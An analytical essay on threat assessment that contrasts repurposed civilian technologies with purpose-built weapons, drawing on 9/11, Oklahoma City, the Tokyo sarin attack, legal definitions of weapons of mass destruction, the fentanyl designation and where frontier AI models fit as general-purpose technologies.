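# Assessing the threat from repurposed general-purpose technologies and from purpose-built weapons

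## What a threat assessment is, and how repurposed technologies differ from weapons

Threat assessment means judging who might cause harm, by what means, how likely they are to succeed and how bad the result would be. Governments do it to decide which attacks to prepare for, and the companies that build the most advanced AI models do a version of it before releasing them. Much of the practice developed around purpose-built weapons such as nerve agents and nuclear warheads. Yet some of the deadliest attacks of recent decades used airliners, fertiliser and lorries, which people make and buy for peaceful purposes. Assessors trained to spot weapons programmes can miss attacks that use such products.

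### The four parts of an assessment

An assessment of a deliberate attack covers the attacker's intent and capability, the target's vulnerability, and the consequences. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010) defines all four. Intent is an adversary's wish or plan to carry out a certain type of attack or to strike a certain type of target. Capability is the ability to attack by a particular method, so a group may be capable of one method but not another. Vulnerability is any physical feature or way of operating that leaves a target open to attack. Consequences are the effects of an attack, which analysts commonly measure in deaths and injuries, financial losses, an organisation's lost ability to do its job, and psychological harm.

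DHS also distinguishes an adversary from a threat. An adversary may intend harm but lack the means to do it, whereas a threat has both the intent and the means. Much of counter-terrorism consists of watching for adversaries who are about to become threats.

The parts fit together by multiplication. DHS splits the chance of a successful attack into two quantities:

$$P(\text{successful attack}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

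Intent and capability affect the chance of an attempt, and vulnerability is the chance that an attempt succeeds. In a DHS example, there is a 5% chance that somebody attacks a facility, a 10% chance that the staff fail to stop the attack and a 30% chance that the security equipment fails too. Multiplying these gives a 0.15% chance of a successful attack. The consequences determine how worrying that chance is. DHS points out that they can also affect the chance itself, because a terrorist, unlike a storm, may choose the target where the damage would be greatest.

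British practice has the same structure. The UK government's National Risk Register, whose current edition came out on 14 July 2026, is the public version of its internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), written for an earlier edition, says that officials combine attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their likely targets into a single percentage. They score impact separately, on seven dimensions that range from deaths to damage to foreign relations. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that the government judges malicious risks over two years and all others over five, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. Even two years may be long for attacks with everyday things, since somebody who needs only a vehicle can go from idea to attack far faster than somebody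 who needs a laboratory.

Some agencies use "threat assessment" more narrowly, to cover only the attacker's side. *Terrorism threat levels*, published by MI5, Britain's domestic security service, lists four factors in setting the national threat level: the available intelligence, the terrorists' capability, their intentions and the timescale. It warns that intelligence will probably reveal only "part of the picture". The wider sense, with all four parts, suits repurposed technologies better because the danger of an ordinary object depends largely on what it can reach. Analysts who instead leave out the attacker and rank scenarios by vulnerability and consequences tend to overrate attacks that nobody can carry out.

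### Design, use and destructiveness

A purpose-built weapon is a device or agent designed to injure, kill or destroy. A general-purpose technology has many legitimate uses, and its makers had no particular harmful use in mind. A repurposed technology is one that was made for a legitimate use and then used to cause harm. The term "dual-use" comes from export control, where it covers goods with both civil and military applications and implies that somebody has already identified the military use, often precisely enough to put the item on a list. Scientists and AI companies now use the term more loosely, for almost anything that can both help and harm.

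"Purpose-built" and "general-purpose" describe what a technology's designers intended, while "repurposed" describes what a user later did with it. An airliner is a general-purpose technology and becomes a repurposed one only when a hijacker uses it as a weapon, without any change to the aircraft. This makes "repurposed" an awkward term for an assessor, who has to judge a technology before anyone has repurposed it.

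Knowing that something is a chemical weapon or a civilian vehicle is not enough to estimate how many people it could kill. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons are usually associated with mass killing, and one of the three CBRN risks in the 2026 register is rated catastrophic in impact, as is a pandemic. But the UK government's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks* describes two attacks on British soil that each led to a single death. Alexander Litvinenko was poisoned with a radioactive isotope in 2006. In 2018, Sergei and Yulia Skripal survived an attack with a military nerve agent, which later killed Dawn Sturgess.

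### Three attacks

On 11 September 2001, nineteen hijackers acting for the Islamist network al Qaeda seized four airliners in the United States. The bipartisan 9/11 Commission counted close to 3,000 dead: more than 2,600 at the World Trade Center, 125 at the Pentagon and 256 on the planes. It put the cost of the operation at $400,000 to $500,000, less than 2% of its estimate of al Qaeda's yearly budget. The Commission said the military was unprepared for "the transformation of commercial aircraft into weapons of mass destruction". Legal definitions of such weapons differ on whether they cover aircraft used this way.

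Six years earlier, on 19 April 1995, Timothy McVeigh, a former soldier with anti-government views, bombed a federal office building in Oklahoma City. The explosion killed 168 people, including 19 young children (DJangi, 2025, *How the Oklahoma City bombing forced Americans to confront a hidden threat*). It injured nearly 700 more (CHDS, *Oklahoma City Bombing*, a summary drawn from the FBI). McVeigh made the bomb from civilian goods, including fertiliser.

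The third attack used a chemical weapon. On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains during the morning commute. The attack killed 14 people and, according to The Japan Times (2025), injured over 6,000. Older accounts often give 12 or 13 deaths; The World's *30 years since Japan's worst domestic terrorist attack* (2025) reports that a dozen people died that day and two others later. Aum had also used sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, killing eight people according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*.

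The Oklahoma City bomb killed twelve times as many people as the Tokyo sarin attack, and the airliners hijacked on September 11 killed more than two hundred times as many. Including Aum's earlier sarin attack in Matsumoto raises the sarin deaths to 22, which hardly changes the comparison. However, if the injured are counted, Tokyo caused far more casualties than Oklahoma City. Three attacks chosen for their contrast cannot establish that civilian goods are generally deadlier than chemical weapons, but they do show that an assessor cannot rank attacks by whether the means was a purpose-built weapon.

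The Oklahoma City case also shows that the definitions can be hard to apply. The finished bomb was a purpose-built weapon because it was designed to kill, but the goods used to make it were repurposed. An airliner, by contrast, can be used in an attack without being converted. How an assessor classifies a bomb like this therefore depends on the stage at which they look. The early stage matters most for preventing an attack, and at that point the assessor can see only ordinary goods held by ordinary people. Some ingredients of chemical weapons also have innocent uses, so the boundary is less clear than the contrast between an airliner and a nerve agent suggests.

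### Four differences

If destructiveness does not separate repurposed technologies from weapons, an assessor needs another criterion for the distinction to be useful. The three attacks suggest four possible criteria.

Acquiring a general-purpose technology need not reveal an intent to do harm, whereas possessing a purpose-built weapon can. Japan has passed laws against making or possessing sarin, so police who find a batch know almost everything they need to know about its owner. The September 11 hijackers opened American bank accounts in their own names, and the 9/11 Commission judged their transactions "unremarkable and essentially invisible" among the billions of dollars moving around the world each day. But the way someone asks for an ordinary service can still arouse suspicion. Zacarias Moussaoui, a possible replacement hijacker, aroused it at a Minnesota flight school by asking for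 fast-track training on large jets, and the authorities arrested him for immigration violations on 16 August 2001.

Nearly all use of a repurposed technology is legitimate, which makes the few attackers hard to pick out. To judge whether a suspicious buyer is an attacker, an investigator starts from the share of users who mean harm, then adjusts it by how much more often attackers do the suspicious thing than innocent people do. Suppose that ten attackers hide among ten million buyers, and that a check catches all ten but wrongly flags one innocent buyer in a thousand. The check produces about 10,000 false alarms for ten true ones. These figures are invented, but real checks for such rare attackers also produce far more false alarms than true ones. Sarin has almost no legitimate users, so a state can ban it and lose next to nothing, while a ban on airliners or fertiliser would do great harm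 in order to stop a few people.

An attacker who repurposes a technology starts with capability that already exists. A group that wants a nerve agent has to find chemists, premises and materials, as Aum did, and an intelligence service can look for signs of each. Al Qaeda did not have to build an airliner, because aircraft makers and airlines had already supplied the speed, the fuel and the routine access to cities. That left the plotters with comparatively little to do, which is why the step from adversary to threat, in DHS's vocabulary, can be short. The 2001 attacks still required preparation: four of the hijackers had trained as pilots, and they had the support of an organisation able to recruit, move people across borders and pay for it all. But an assessor who looks only at what the attackers have built will underrate them, because others have supplied most of the capability.

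The damage depends heavily on the target. The September 11 hijackings are close to a natural experiment, because the means was the same in each case but the death tolls differed enormously. Two airliners struck towers where up to 50,000 people worked, and more than 2,600 died there. A third hit the Pentagon, killing 125 people on the ground. The fourth crashed in a Pennsylvania field after its passengers fought back, and killed only those aboard. Vulnerability mattered as well as the number of people present, since air crews had trained for hijackers who wanted to land and negotiate. The British risk register partly reflects the importance of the target. Its entry for ordinary terrorism, which can involve vehicles, knives, explosives or fire, is named after the target, "publicly accessible locations", while its CBRN entries are named after the weapon.

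Of the four, dependence on the target is the least reliable way to distinguish repurposed technologies from weapons. Sarin and bombs also do more harm in some places than in others. But their harm depends less on the target, because an agent designed to kill is dangerous to anyone exposed to it, while a parked lorry is dangerous to nobody.

### Where a frontier AI system fits

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind the best-known chatbots, together with the tools and safeguards around it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that at least 700 million people use leading systems every week, and that the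 technology already has useful applications in healthcare, research and education.

By design, such a system belongs with the airliner and the lorry, but it fits badly there because it is neither a device nor a material. It supplies knowledge, such as an explanation that a beginner would otherwise need from an expert, and labour, such as writing a program. Neither injures anyone directly, so any harm comes through some other means. Of the four parts of an assessment, such a system mostly affects the attacker's capability.

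A general-purpose technology may also help someone make a purpose-built weapon. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new AI models because testing before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. That is weaker evidence than a finding that the models would give such help. Fertiliser can also be repurposed, but it never raised this concern. A technology that hundreds of millions of people use harmlessly might make it easier to build a weapon from the most restricted class, so an assessor who treats it only as a general-purpose technology or only as a weapon will miss part of the problem.

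When the target is a computer network, the labour can also come closer to being the attack itself, because a system that writes and runs programs needs no separate device to do damage. The UK government notes in its 2026 guide that AI can automate the launch of cyber attacks, which makes them faster, and easier for people who could not have mounted them before.

Three of the four differences apply fairly well to these systems. Opening an account reveals almost nothing about intent. Legitimate use is so common that a check that wrongly flagged one user in 10,000 would flag about 70,000 innocent people among 700 million. The capability exists before any attacker seeks it, and unlike an airliner's, it can be unknown to the maker, which is why companies test for it. The fourth difference, that the harm depends on the target, applies less well. Because a weapon or a lorry comes between the system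 and the harm, the harm depends first on the materials, skill and access the user already has.

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers receives every request, so it may find evidence of intent that was missing at the time of purchase. This gives defenders an advantage they lack with ordinary goods such as fertiliser, whose sellers cannot see how buyers use it. If the company publishes the model for anyone to download, it can no longer see how those copies are used.

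## Defining a weapon by its type, its purpose or its effects

An assessor has to decide which objects to examine before judging attackers or targets. An object counts under a test of type if it belongs to a listed class of weapon, and under a test of purpose if somebody designed it for harm or means to use it that way. Under a test of effects, it counts if it could kill or destroy on a large enough scale. Most official definitions mix these tests, and much of the confusion over the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD) arises because officials use it with different tests in mind.

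### The United Nations list

The standard international definition of WMD arose from the need to divide work between two UN commissions. In 1946 the General Assembly asked one commission to work on eliminating atomic weapons and other major weapons "adaptable to mass destruction". The Security Council then set up a Commission for Conventional Armaments to deal with all other weapons, and its members needed to know which weapons they did not cover. On 12 August 1948 they agreed that WMD included atomic explosive weapons, weapons using radioactive material, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons with characteristics "comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or of the other weapons listed.

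The list defines weapons by type, which has the great advantage that diplomats can apply it without arguing about casualties or motives. But it left out weapons that had already killed on an enormous scale, because they were classed as conventional armaments. American incendiary bombs, for example, killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night in March 1945, which is in the same range as estimates for Hiroshima.

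The clause on future weapons adds a vague test of effects. The commission set no minimum number of deaths, so a new weapon might have to match the atomic bomb, or it might only have to match a lethal chemical weapon, which can kill a handful of people. The clause also covers only things developed as weapons. Disarmament diplomats in Geneva have had "new types" of WMD on their agenda since the 1970s but have never agreed to add one to the list.

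### Purpose in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical weapons are hard to define with a list, because many poisons have peaceful uses and chemists can always make new ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, therefore defines them by purpose. Under Article II, every toxic chemical, and every precursor of one, is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose that the convention permits and the types and quantities held are consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion, where "general purpose" refers to the breadth of the ban, not to general-purpose technology.

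Waterworks use chlorine to disinfect drinking water, and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. It is toxic, so the criterion applies to it. A waterworks' normal stock is not a weapon, because treating water is a permitted purpose and the quantity matches that purpose. If a government sets aside some of the same chlorine to gas a town, that chlorine is a chemical weapon from the moment the government intends the attack, even though the substance is unchanged. Munitions specifically designed to release chlorine are also chemical weapons, under a separate part of the article.

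Because the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon by its purpose, a chemical can count as one without being on the convention's schedules, the lists of chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors must watch. Chlorine is not on the schedules, but investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the convention, could still treat it as a chemical weapon in Syria. In January 2023 they found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used it in Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people whom they could name. The nerve agent used in Salisbury in 2018 was not on the schedules at the time either. Member states added that family of agents in 2019, but it was already a chemical weapon because nobody had a permitted purpose for it.

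The criterion's requirement about types and quantities lets inspectors assess intent by comparing a stock of chemicals with the business that supposedly needs it. This check works well on states and factories, but much less well on an individual holding a small amount of a common chemical, because a small amount is consistent with almost any innocent purpose.

Read literally, the criterion also covers much that nobody would call a weapon of mass destruction. Federal prosecutors used the statute that implements the convention in US law to charge Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had used toxic chemicals against her husband's lover and caused a minor burn on the lover's thumb. In 2014 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Bond. The majority held that Congress had not clearly meant the statute to reach a purely local assault. Justice Antonin Scalia reached the same result on constitutional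 grounds, but he thought the statute's words plainly covered what she had done. His reading is reasonable, since a pure test of purpose has no minimum size. The majority therefore had to find a limit elsewhere.

Governments also disagree about which purposes the convention permits. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre with an incapacitating agent from the fentanyl family, and well over 100 hostages died, most of them from the agent's effects. This raised the question of whether the convention's exception for law enforcement covers such use. In 2021 the convention's member states decided, over Russian objections, that police use of such agents in aerosol form is inconsistent with the exception.

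### Design and end use in export control

American export control applies the purpose test both when engineers design a product and when somebody sends it abroad.

Many entries on the US control lists cover items "specially designed" for a listed use. The Commerce Department has used the current definition since 2013, and exporters often call it "catch and release". The definition catches an item if its developers gave it properties that are peculiarly responsible for the performance described in the list. It also catches a part that is for use in or with a listed product. Exceptions then release many of these items. Ordinary screws and bolts are released whatever they are used in; otherwise, a bolt would count as a military item because it fits a fighter aircraft. A part is also released if it has the same function and fit as one already used in an uncontrolled product that is in production.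 Other parts can be released if documents written during their development show that the engineers meant them for general use.

The chemical weapons criterion depends on what the present holder intends, whereas the "specially designed" test in export controls depends mostly on what the designer intended, perhaps years earlier. The export test is easier to apply because investigators can consult design files, while a holder's intentions are mostly undocumented. However, a general-purpose product will usually fall outside the export test, whoever is buying it.

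The end-use rules are meant to close that gap. A US exporter needs a licence for almost any item, even one that is on no control list, if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it in chemical or biological weapons, in certain missile programmes or in unsafeguarded nuclear work. Knowledge includes awareness that such use is highly probable, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by declining to ask questions. The department can also inform an exporter that a particular sale needs a licence.

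The US government can stop the sale of an ordinary pump or refrigerator to a weapons laboratory, which is close to what an assessor of repurposed technologies would want. But it can do this only if there is a transfer to control and somebody knows, or ought to know, what the buyer is planning. Many attacks with civilian goods involve no export, and the seller has no more reason to suspect the attacker than any other customer.

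### How the American definitions widened and narrowed

The US Defense Department's 1961 definition was close to the UN list. It covered nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons capable of a high order of destruction or killing large numbers of people.

Congress went much further in 1994, when it made it a crime to use a weapon of mass destruction. The statute, 18 U.S.C. 2332a, covers chemical, biological and radiological weapons, as well as any "destructive device", a term borrowed from firearms law. *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem* (Franklin, 2019) lists the devices included in that term, which are bombs, grenades, rockets, missiles, mines, and most guns with a barrel more than half an inch across, except shotguns. The statute sets no minimum number of deaths. Prosecutors used it against Timothy McVeigh for the Oklahoma City bombing and against Dzhokhar Tsarnaev,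 one of two brothers whose bombs at the 2013 Boston Marathon killed three people. This is a peculiar definition of mass destruction, but it gives federal prosecutors a serious charge for nearly any bombing, with penalties up to life imprisonment, or the death penalty if someone dies.

The Defense Department widened its own definition in 1998 by adding high explosives. It kept the condition that a weapon be capable of a high order of destruction but set no threshold, so it was unclear how large a bomb had to be to qualify.

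That vagueness became a practical problem when a military command had to act on the term. Carus (2012) recounts in *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction" (Revised)* that in January 2005 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld put US Strategic Command, best known for running the American nuclear forces, in charge of integrating the Defense Department's efforts to combat WMD. If WMD included high explosives, the command could have been responsible for countering roadside bombs in Iraq, which other parts of the department were already fighting, and arguably enemy artillery as well.

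The wide definition also made policy unworkable. The United States wanted to keep WMD out of the hands of hostile states, but every state with an army has high explosives. On a loose reading, Iraq undoubtedly had WMD in 2003, because it had large conventional bombs. A definition that settles the dispute over Iraq's weapons so trivially is of little use to a planner.

Equipment and training pose a further difficulty, because a unit that can handle one kind of weapon may be unable to handle another. Troops who enter a contaminated area need detectors, protective suits and decontamination, while troops facing a car bomb have quite different needs. Franklin argues that officials who treat WMD, CBRN and CBRNE as synonyms can hamper coordination between agencies and mislead the public about how well defended the country is.

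In 2009 the department went back to CBRN weapons, again with the condition that they be capable of a high order of destruction or of mass casualties. The wording that Franklin quotes also excludes the means of delivery where it is separable from the weapon, so the definition covers a nuclear warhead but not the missile that carries it. Congress left the criminal statute unchanged, and both definitions have been in use ever since. There are practical reasons for having both. A prosecutor can use a wide meaning because he applies the term to one defendant after the event, but a commander needs a narrow one because he has to buy equipment and divide up responsibilities beforehand.

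Neither definition works very well for assessing repurposed technologies. The narrow one excludes them, and the wide one adds bombs, which are also purpose-built, so it still assumes that a weapon is something made to be one. In 2004, some American planners tried to solve this problem by referring to weapons of mass destruction "or effect", which moved the test towards outcomes.

### The airliner and the Moussaoui case

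Under the UN definition, the airliners of September 11 were not WMD. Airliners are not on the 1948 list, and they do not fit the clause on future weapons because Boeing developed them to carry passengers. Even the Defense Department's wider definition, in force that day, fits badly, because an airliner is not a high explosive. Its current version explicitly excludes vehicles that carry a weapon, although that exclusion makes little sense for a hijacked aircraft, which is both the vehicle and the weapon.

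The purpose tests work a little better for a hijacked airliner. The chemical weapons criterion does not apply directly, because a crashing aircraft does not kill through toxicity, but by the same logic an airliner would be a weapon in the hands of anyone who intends to crash it into a building. The export tests fail entirely, because nobody specially designed the aircraft for an attack, and the hijackers bought tickets rather than buying or importing the aircraft itself.

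The prosecution of Zacarias Moussaoui, whom the authorities had arrested after his flight school grew suspicious, illustrates how hard it is to show purpose from ordinary conduct. The *Superseding Indictment* (2002) in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia lists 110 overt acts in support of its first count. They include training in Afghan camps and public threats by Osama bin Laden, but also flying lessons, gym memberships, bank transfers and airline bookings, nearly all of which would mean nothing on their own. Investigators assembled the list with months of hindsight, whereas an assessor in the summer of 2001 would have had only scattered pieces of it.

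The fourth of the six counts alleged a WMD conspiracy in which the weapons were "airplanes intended for use as missiles, bombs, and similar devices". Prosecutors chose those words to match the definition of a destructive device, which covers bombs, missiles and similar devices. Their argument is weakened by the definition's exclusion of anything "neither designed nor redesigned for use as a weapon". A defence lawyer could say that the hijackers redesigned nothing, because they flew the aircraft as built. A prosecutor could reply that a loaded airliner aimed at a tower functions as a missile, and that Congress is unlikely to have meant to exclude it. They would be disagreeing about whether the designer's purpose or the user's determines what counts as a weapon.

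The reading was never tested at a contested trial in Moussaoui's case. In February 2003 he asked the judge, Leonie Brinkema, to strike passages about bin Laden's interest in nuclear weapons. According to the court's *Order* of that month, prosecutors answered that the indictment did not limit which type of WMD the conspirators had meant to use. Brinkema kept the passages in and said that the nature and scope of the conspiracies were questions for a jury. But Moussaoui pleaded guilty in 2005, so no jury had to decide whether he was guilty.

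The issue did not come up the following year either. In the court's *Memorandum Opinion* of February 2006, Brinkema discussed at length whether two of the other charges could carry the death penalty, and struck it from the aircraft piracy charge. About the WMD charge, she noted only that Moussaoui did not dispute that it could carry the death penalty. Her *Order* (2006) of the same day sent the WMD charge and two others to the sentencing trial.

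The nearest thing to a judicial definition came a few weeks later. The Los Angeles Times' *'Weapons of Mass Destruction' Defined for Moussaoui Jury* reports that the jurors deciding whether Moussaoui was eligible for execution asked what the phrase meant in law. Brinkema answered that, for this trial, it covered the use of aircraft as "missiles, bombs or similar devices". A federal judge was thus willing to put the prosecutors' reading to a jury, but her answer is much weaker support for that reading than a ruling made after both sides had argued the point, because she was explaining a charge to which Moussaoui had already pleaded guilty.

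Moussaoui received a life sentence, and the appeal judges affirmed the judgment on 4 January 2010, according to the court's docket for *USA v. Moussaoui*. The case shows that the Justice Department thought the charge worth bringing and that the charge was still in place at sentencing. It does not prove that an airliner is legally a weapon of mass destruction, because upholding a conviction that rests on a guilty plea does not by itself settle what a statute covers.

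A test of effects clearly counts the airliners that hit the World Trade Center as weapons, but not the one that crashed in Pennsylvania and killed only those aboard. The assessor also has to apply the test before any attack, when an aircraft could do great harm but almost certainly will not. If the potential for great harm is enough, every airliner in the world would be in scope, along with dams, chemical plants and fuel depots. The test would catch dangers that the lists miss, but it would also give the assessor far too much to examine.

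### Fentanyl as a weapon of mass destruction

On 15 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14367, which designated fentanyl as a weapon of mass destruction (WMD). Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that doctors use for severe pain and in anaesthesia, and that criminals make and sell illegally. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), applies to "illicit fentanyl" and the core chemicals used to make it.

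Trump's reasons in the order belong to different tests. He called illicit fentanyl "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic" because of its potency, which is an argument from type, and cited hundreds of thousands of overdose deaths, which is an argument from effects. He also said that sales of the drug fund assassinations, terrorism and insurgency, and warned that an organised enemy could use it in a concentrated, large-scale attack. In the US Drug Enforcement Administration's *Fentanyl Designated a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), the agency's head relied on effects alone, calling fentanyl "a mass-casualty threat, not a routine narcotics case".

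The deaths in the Moscow theatre give the warning about an attack some basis. But the 1994 statute would already cover a terrorist who used the drug to poison a crowd, because it includes weapons that use toxic chemicals to kill. The order is mostly about trafficking, where the case rests on the number of deaths.

Fentanyl kills many people, although fewer than the president claimed. At the signing he said that two to three hundred thousand people die every year, a figure that Michigan Public's *Trump designates street fentanyl as WMD, escalating militarization of drug war* (2025) called wildly inflated. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention provisionally counted about 48,000 deaths involving synthetic opioids in 2024, most of them from fentanyl. Even that is some sixteen times the toll of September 11. If deaths were the only test, fentanyl would have a stronger claim to being a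 weapon of mass destruction than nerve agents, and so would cars, which kill roughly 40,000 Americans a year. But people generally reserve "weapon" for things used with the intent to hurt others, and drug dealers usually want their customers to stay alive and keep buying.

The order treats fentanyl as illicit if somebody makes it, distributes it, or holds it for those purposes in breach of the Controlled Substances Act. This somewhat resembles the general-purpose criterion, since the same molecule is a medicine in a hospital and a WMD on the street. But the criterion depends on whether somebody intends to poison people, whereas a dealer can meet the order's definition by supplying the drug unlawfully, without wanting anybody to die.

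This seems hard to reconcile with the criminal statute. Section 2332a, as Franklin quotes it, requires a chemical weapon to be "designed or intended to cause death or serious bodily injury". A president cannot rewrite the statute by executive order, and this order requires officials to act consistently with existing law. Prosecutors might argue that a particular dealer knew his supply would kill, but they would have to prove much more than a drug sale.

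The order's practical instructions matter more, at least at first. Beck (2025), in *Executive Order Designates Fentanyl as Weapon of Mass Destruction*, summarises them and notes that they came during a controversy over American military strikes on boats allegedly carrying drugs. The attorney general must pursue trafficking cases and longer sentences. She and the defence secretary must decide whether the threat justifies military help for law enforcement. The armed forces must add illicit fentanyl to their directives on domestic chemical incidents, and the Department of Homeland Security must use intelligence on WMD to find smuggling networks.

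Critics think the label will do harm. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Labels Fentanyl 'Weapon of Mass Destruction'* (2025) warns of militarised policing and abusive military action, and argues that overdoses call for public health measures instead. Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?* notes that the order gives only examples of the precursor chemicals, perhaps so that traffickers cannot evade it by changing a formula, but that this leaves legitimate businesses unsure when they might be accused of assisting WMD terrorism. It adds that many dealers are themselves users who share drugs with friends, and they may not call for help when somebody overdoses if they fear a WMD charge.

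The Brookings commentary also raises the objection that matters most for threat assessment, which is that WMD plots are very rare, while fentanyl dealing happens everywhere and police already lack the resources to keep up with it. A warning system designed for a few grave cases works because the people who run it can treat each one as an emergency. They would soon stop doing that if they had to do it for every drug deal, and the rare radiological plot might then get the same weak response. Brookings fears that the designation could start a trend that weakens controls on nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons.

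According to Brookings, agencies including the DEA resisted the same designation for fentanyl during Trump's first term, saying they had adequate tools. The drug's pharmacology has not changed since then, which is a reason to suspect that the designation reflects a choice about how to respond more than a discovery about the drug.

### Applying the tests to an AI model

An AI model is not on the UN list, and its makers did not design it to kill anyone. The Commerce Department briefly tried something like a type test. In January 2025 it added the unpublished weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) of the most heavily trained models to its export control list, using the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in for danger. In May 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. Computation measures how much effort went into a model, and only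 indirectly what anyone could do with it.

The purpose tests apply more naturally to a user than to the model, since one person may ask it for help with homework and another for help with a poison. A supplier who knowingly helps the second person may be breaking the law, but it is hard for a supplier to know what a user intends. Some recent AI laws use an effects test, defining the gravest risks by deaths or financial damage. This test has the same problem here as with the airliner, and the problem is worse because the developer may not yet know what a new model can do.

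An assessor needs more than one test. Effects are the best guide to what to examine first, because only the effects test would have let an assessor pick out the airliner in advance without knowing of a plot. Purpose is better for deciding whom to investigate, and lists are better for deciding what to ban, because people can only obey a ban if they can tell what it covers. The table compares how the three tests apply to four objects, and its last row gives the main thing each test misses.

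| | Type | Purpose | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical shell | In scope: the UN list covers lethal chemical weapons | In scope: its designers meant it to poison people | Usually in scope, though a single shell may kill few people or none |
| Industrial chemical, such as chlorine | Out of scope as a substance; no schedule of the convention includes it | Depends on the holder: out at a waterworks, in if somebody means to poison people with it | In scope where a release could reach many people |
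| Airliner | Out of scope | Out by design; in scope once a hijacker means to crash it | In scope, but so is every other airliner |
| AI model | Out of the UN list | Out by design; depends on what each user wants | Uncertain until somebody tests it, and dependent on the user's other means |
| What the test misses | New or ordinary things that nobody has listed, and the small scale of many attacks with listed weapons | Intent that nobody has yet detected, and the difference between a minor assault and a massacre | Whether anybody wants to cause the harm, and which of many dangerous things to examine first |

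## Weapons of mass effect: where the term came from and why it did not last

In the early 2000s some American officials began to write of weapons of "mass effect" as well as "mass destruction", to bring attacks like September 11 into their planning. The older term seemed to leave out attacks that might wreck an economy or terrify a population while killing few people. The new one lasted only a few years in official strategy, mainly because its users could not agree on which effects counted or who should deal with them.

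### The wording of the 2004 strategy

The idea of "weapons of mass effect" is older than the term. In 1999 a US commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman predicted that hostile states and groups would acquire weapons of "mass destruction and mass disruption" and that some would use them. It is unclear who first used the term.

*The National Military Strategy of the United States of America* (2004), in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out what the armed forces should prepare for, brought the word "effect" to the top level of American military planning. It used the term "weapons of mass destruction or effect" (WMD/E), which covered CBRN weapons, enhanced high explosives and less conventional means that "may rely more on disruptive impact than destructive kinetic effects". The Joint Chiefs gave the examples of cyber attacks on American commercial computer systems and attacks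 on transport networks, and argued that either might do more economic or psychological damage than a small release of a lethal agent.

The argument is reasonable, because a small chemical attack may kill one or two people, while a few days without flights or bank payments would affect millions. The wording also suits repurposed technologies much better than the older definitions do, because an assessor can include a hijacked airliner without arguing that it is a kind of bomb.

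The Joint Chiefs' definition included attacks on transport networks, which could involve explosives, malware or a lorry parked across a railway line. This stretched "weapon" to cover almost any way of causing serious trouble. The Joint Chiefs expected the impact to be potentially devastating but gave no figure for deaths or losses. Thieves who steal signalling cable also disrupt a transport network, and planners could not tell from the definition how much worse than that an attack had to be.

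### The 2006 task force

The Homeland Security Advisory Council, an independent panel advising the US secretary of homeland security, took up the phrase in 2005. It formed a task force under Lydia Thomas, head of the research company Mitretek Systems. That April, Nextgov's *Task force studies WMD threats* described the task force's subject as weapons of mass effect. At that stage, the term oddly grouped WMD with the terrorists transporting them and the damage they do to society and the economy.

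The task force met twelve times between March and October and produced a tidier definition. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Preventing the Entry of Weapons of Mass Effect Into the United States* (2006), published on 10 January, defined weapons of mass effect (WME) as those capable of "grave destructive, psychological and/or economic damage" to the country, and listed chemical, biological, nuclear, radiological and explosive weapons among them.

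The definition therefore starts as a test of effects but becomes a list of types. The word "include" could leave the list open, but Thomas closed it when she presented the report. According to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Meeting* (2006), she said that the study covered grave damage caused with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive devices. The task force had wanted to be inclusive and to "over-define, if you will, mass destruction". It defined the harm broadly, since a weapon no longer had to kill many people to count, but it defined the means more narrowly than the Joint Chiefs had. Its definition dropped cyber attacks and had no obvious place for a crashed airliner, although the September 11 attacks had happened less than five years earlier.

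Most of this follows from the question the council had asked the task force, which was how to keep weapons of mass effect, and the people who would use them, from entering the United States. The members acknowledged that the weapons on their list differ greatly, but they grouped them because keeping them out requires similar measures, such as intelligence from abroad, detectors and cargo inspection. They divided the work into air, land and sea routes. Thomas said that even the border was difficult to define, because many travellers first arrive at an international airport far inland.

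A cyber attack does not fit this scheme. The report explains in a footnote that the task force left out cyber threats because attackers can launch them from outside the country. That makes sense for a study of border security, since customs officers cannot stop malware, but not for a study of mass effect, because an attack that needs no entry is harder to prevent and no less damaging. Thomas instead told the council that others were already studying the subject. Both explanations may be true, but neither concerns how much damage a cyber attack could do.

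The charge also excluded attackers who were already in the United States. The task force noted that weapons of mass effect and their components can be found inside the country. It used this as a reason to watch for people as well as cargo, since a terrorist could arrive with nothing and obtain what he needed after landing. It did not extend this reasoning to residents and citizens, who could obtain the same things without crossing a border.

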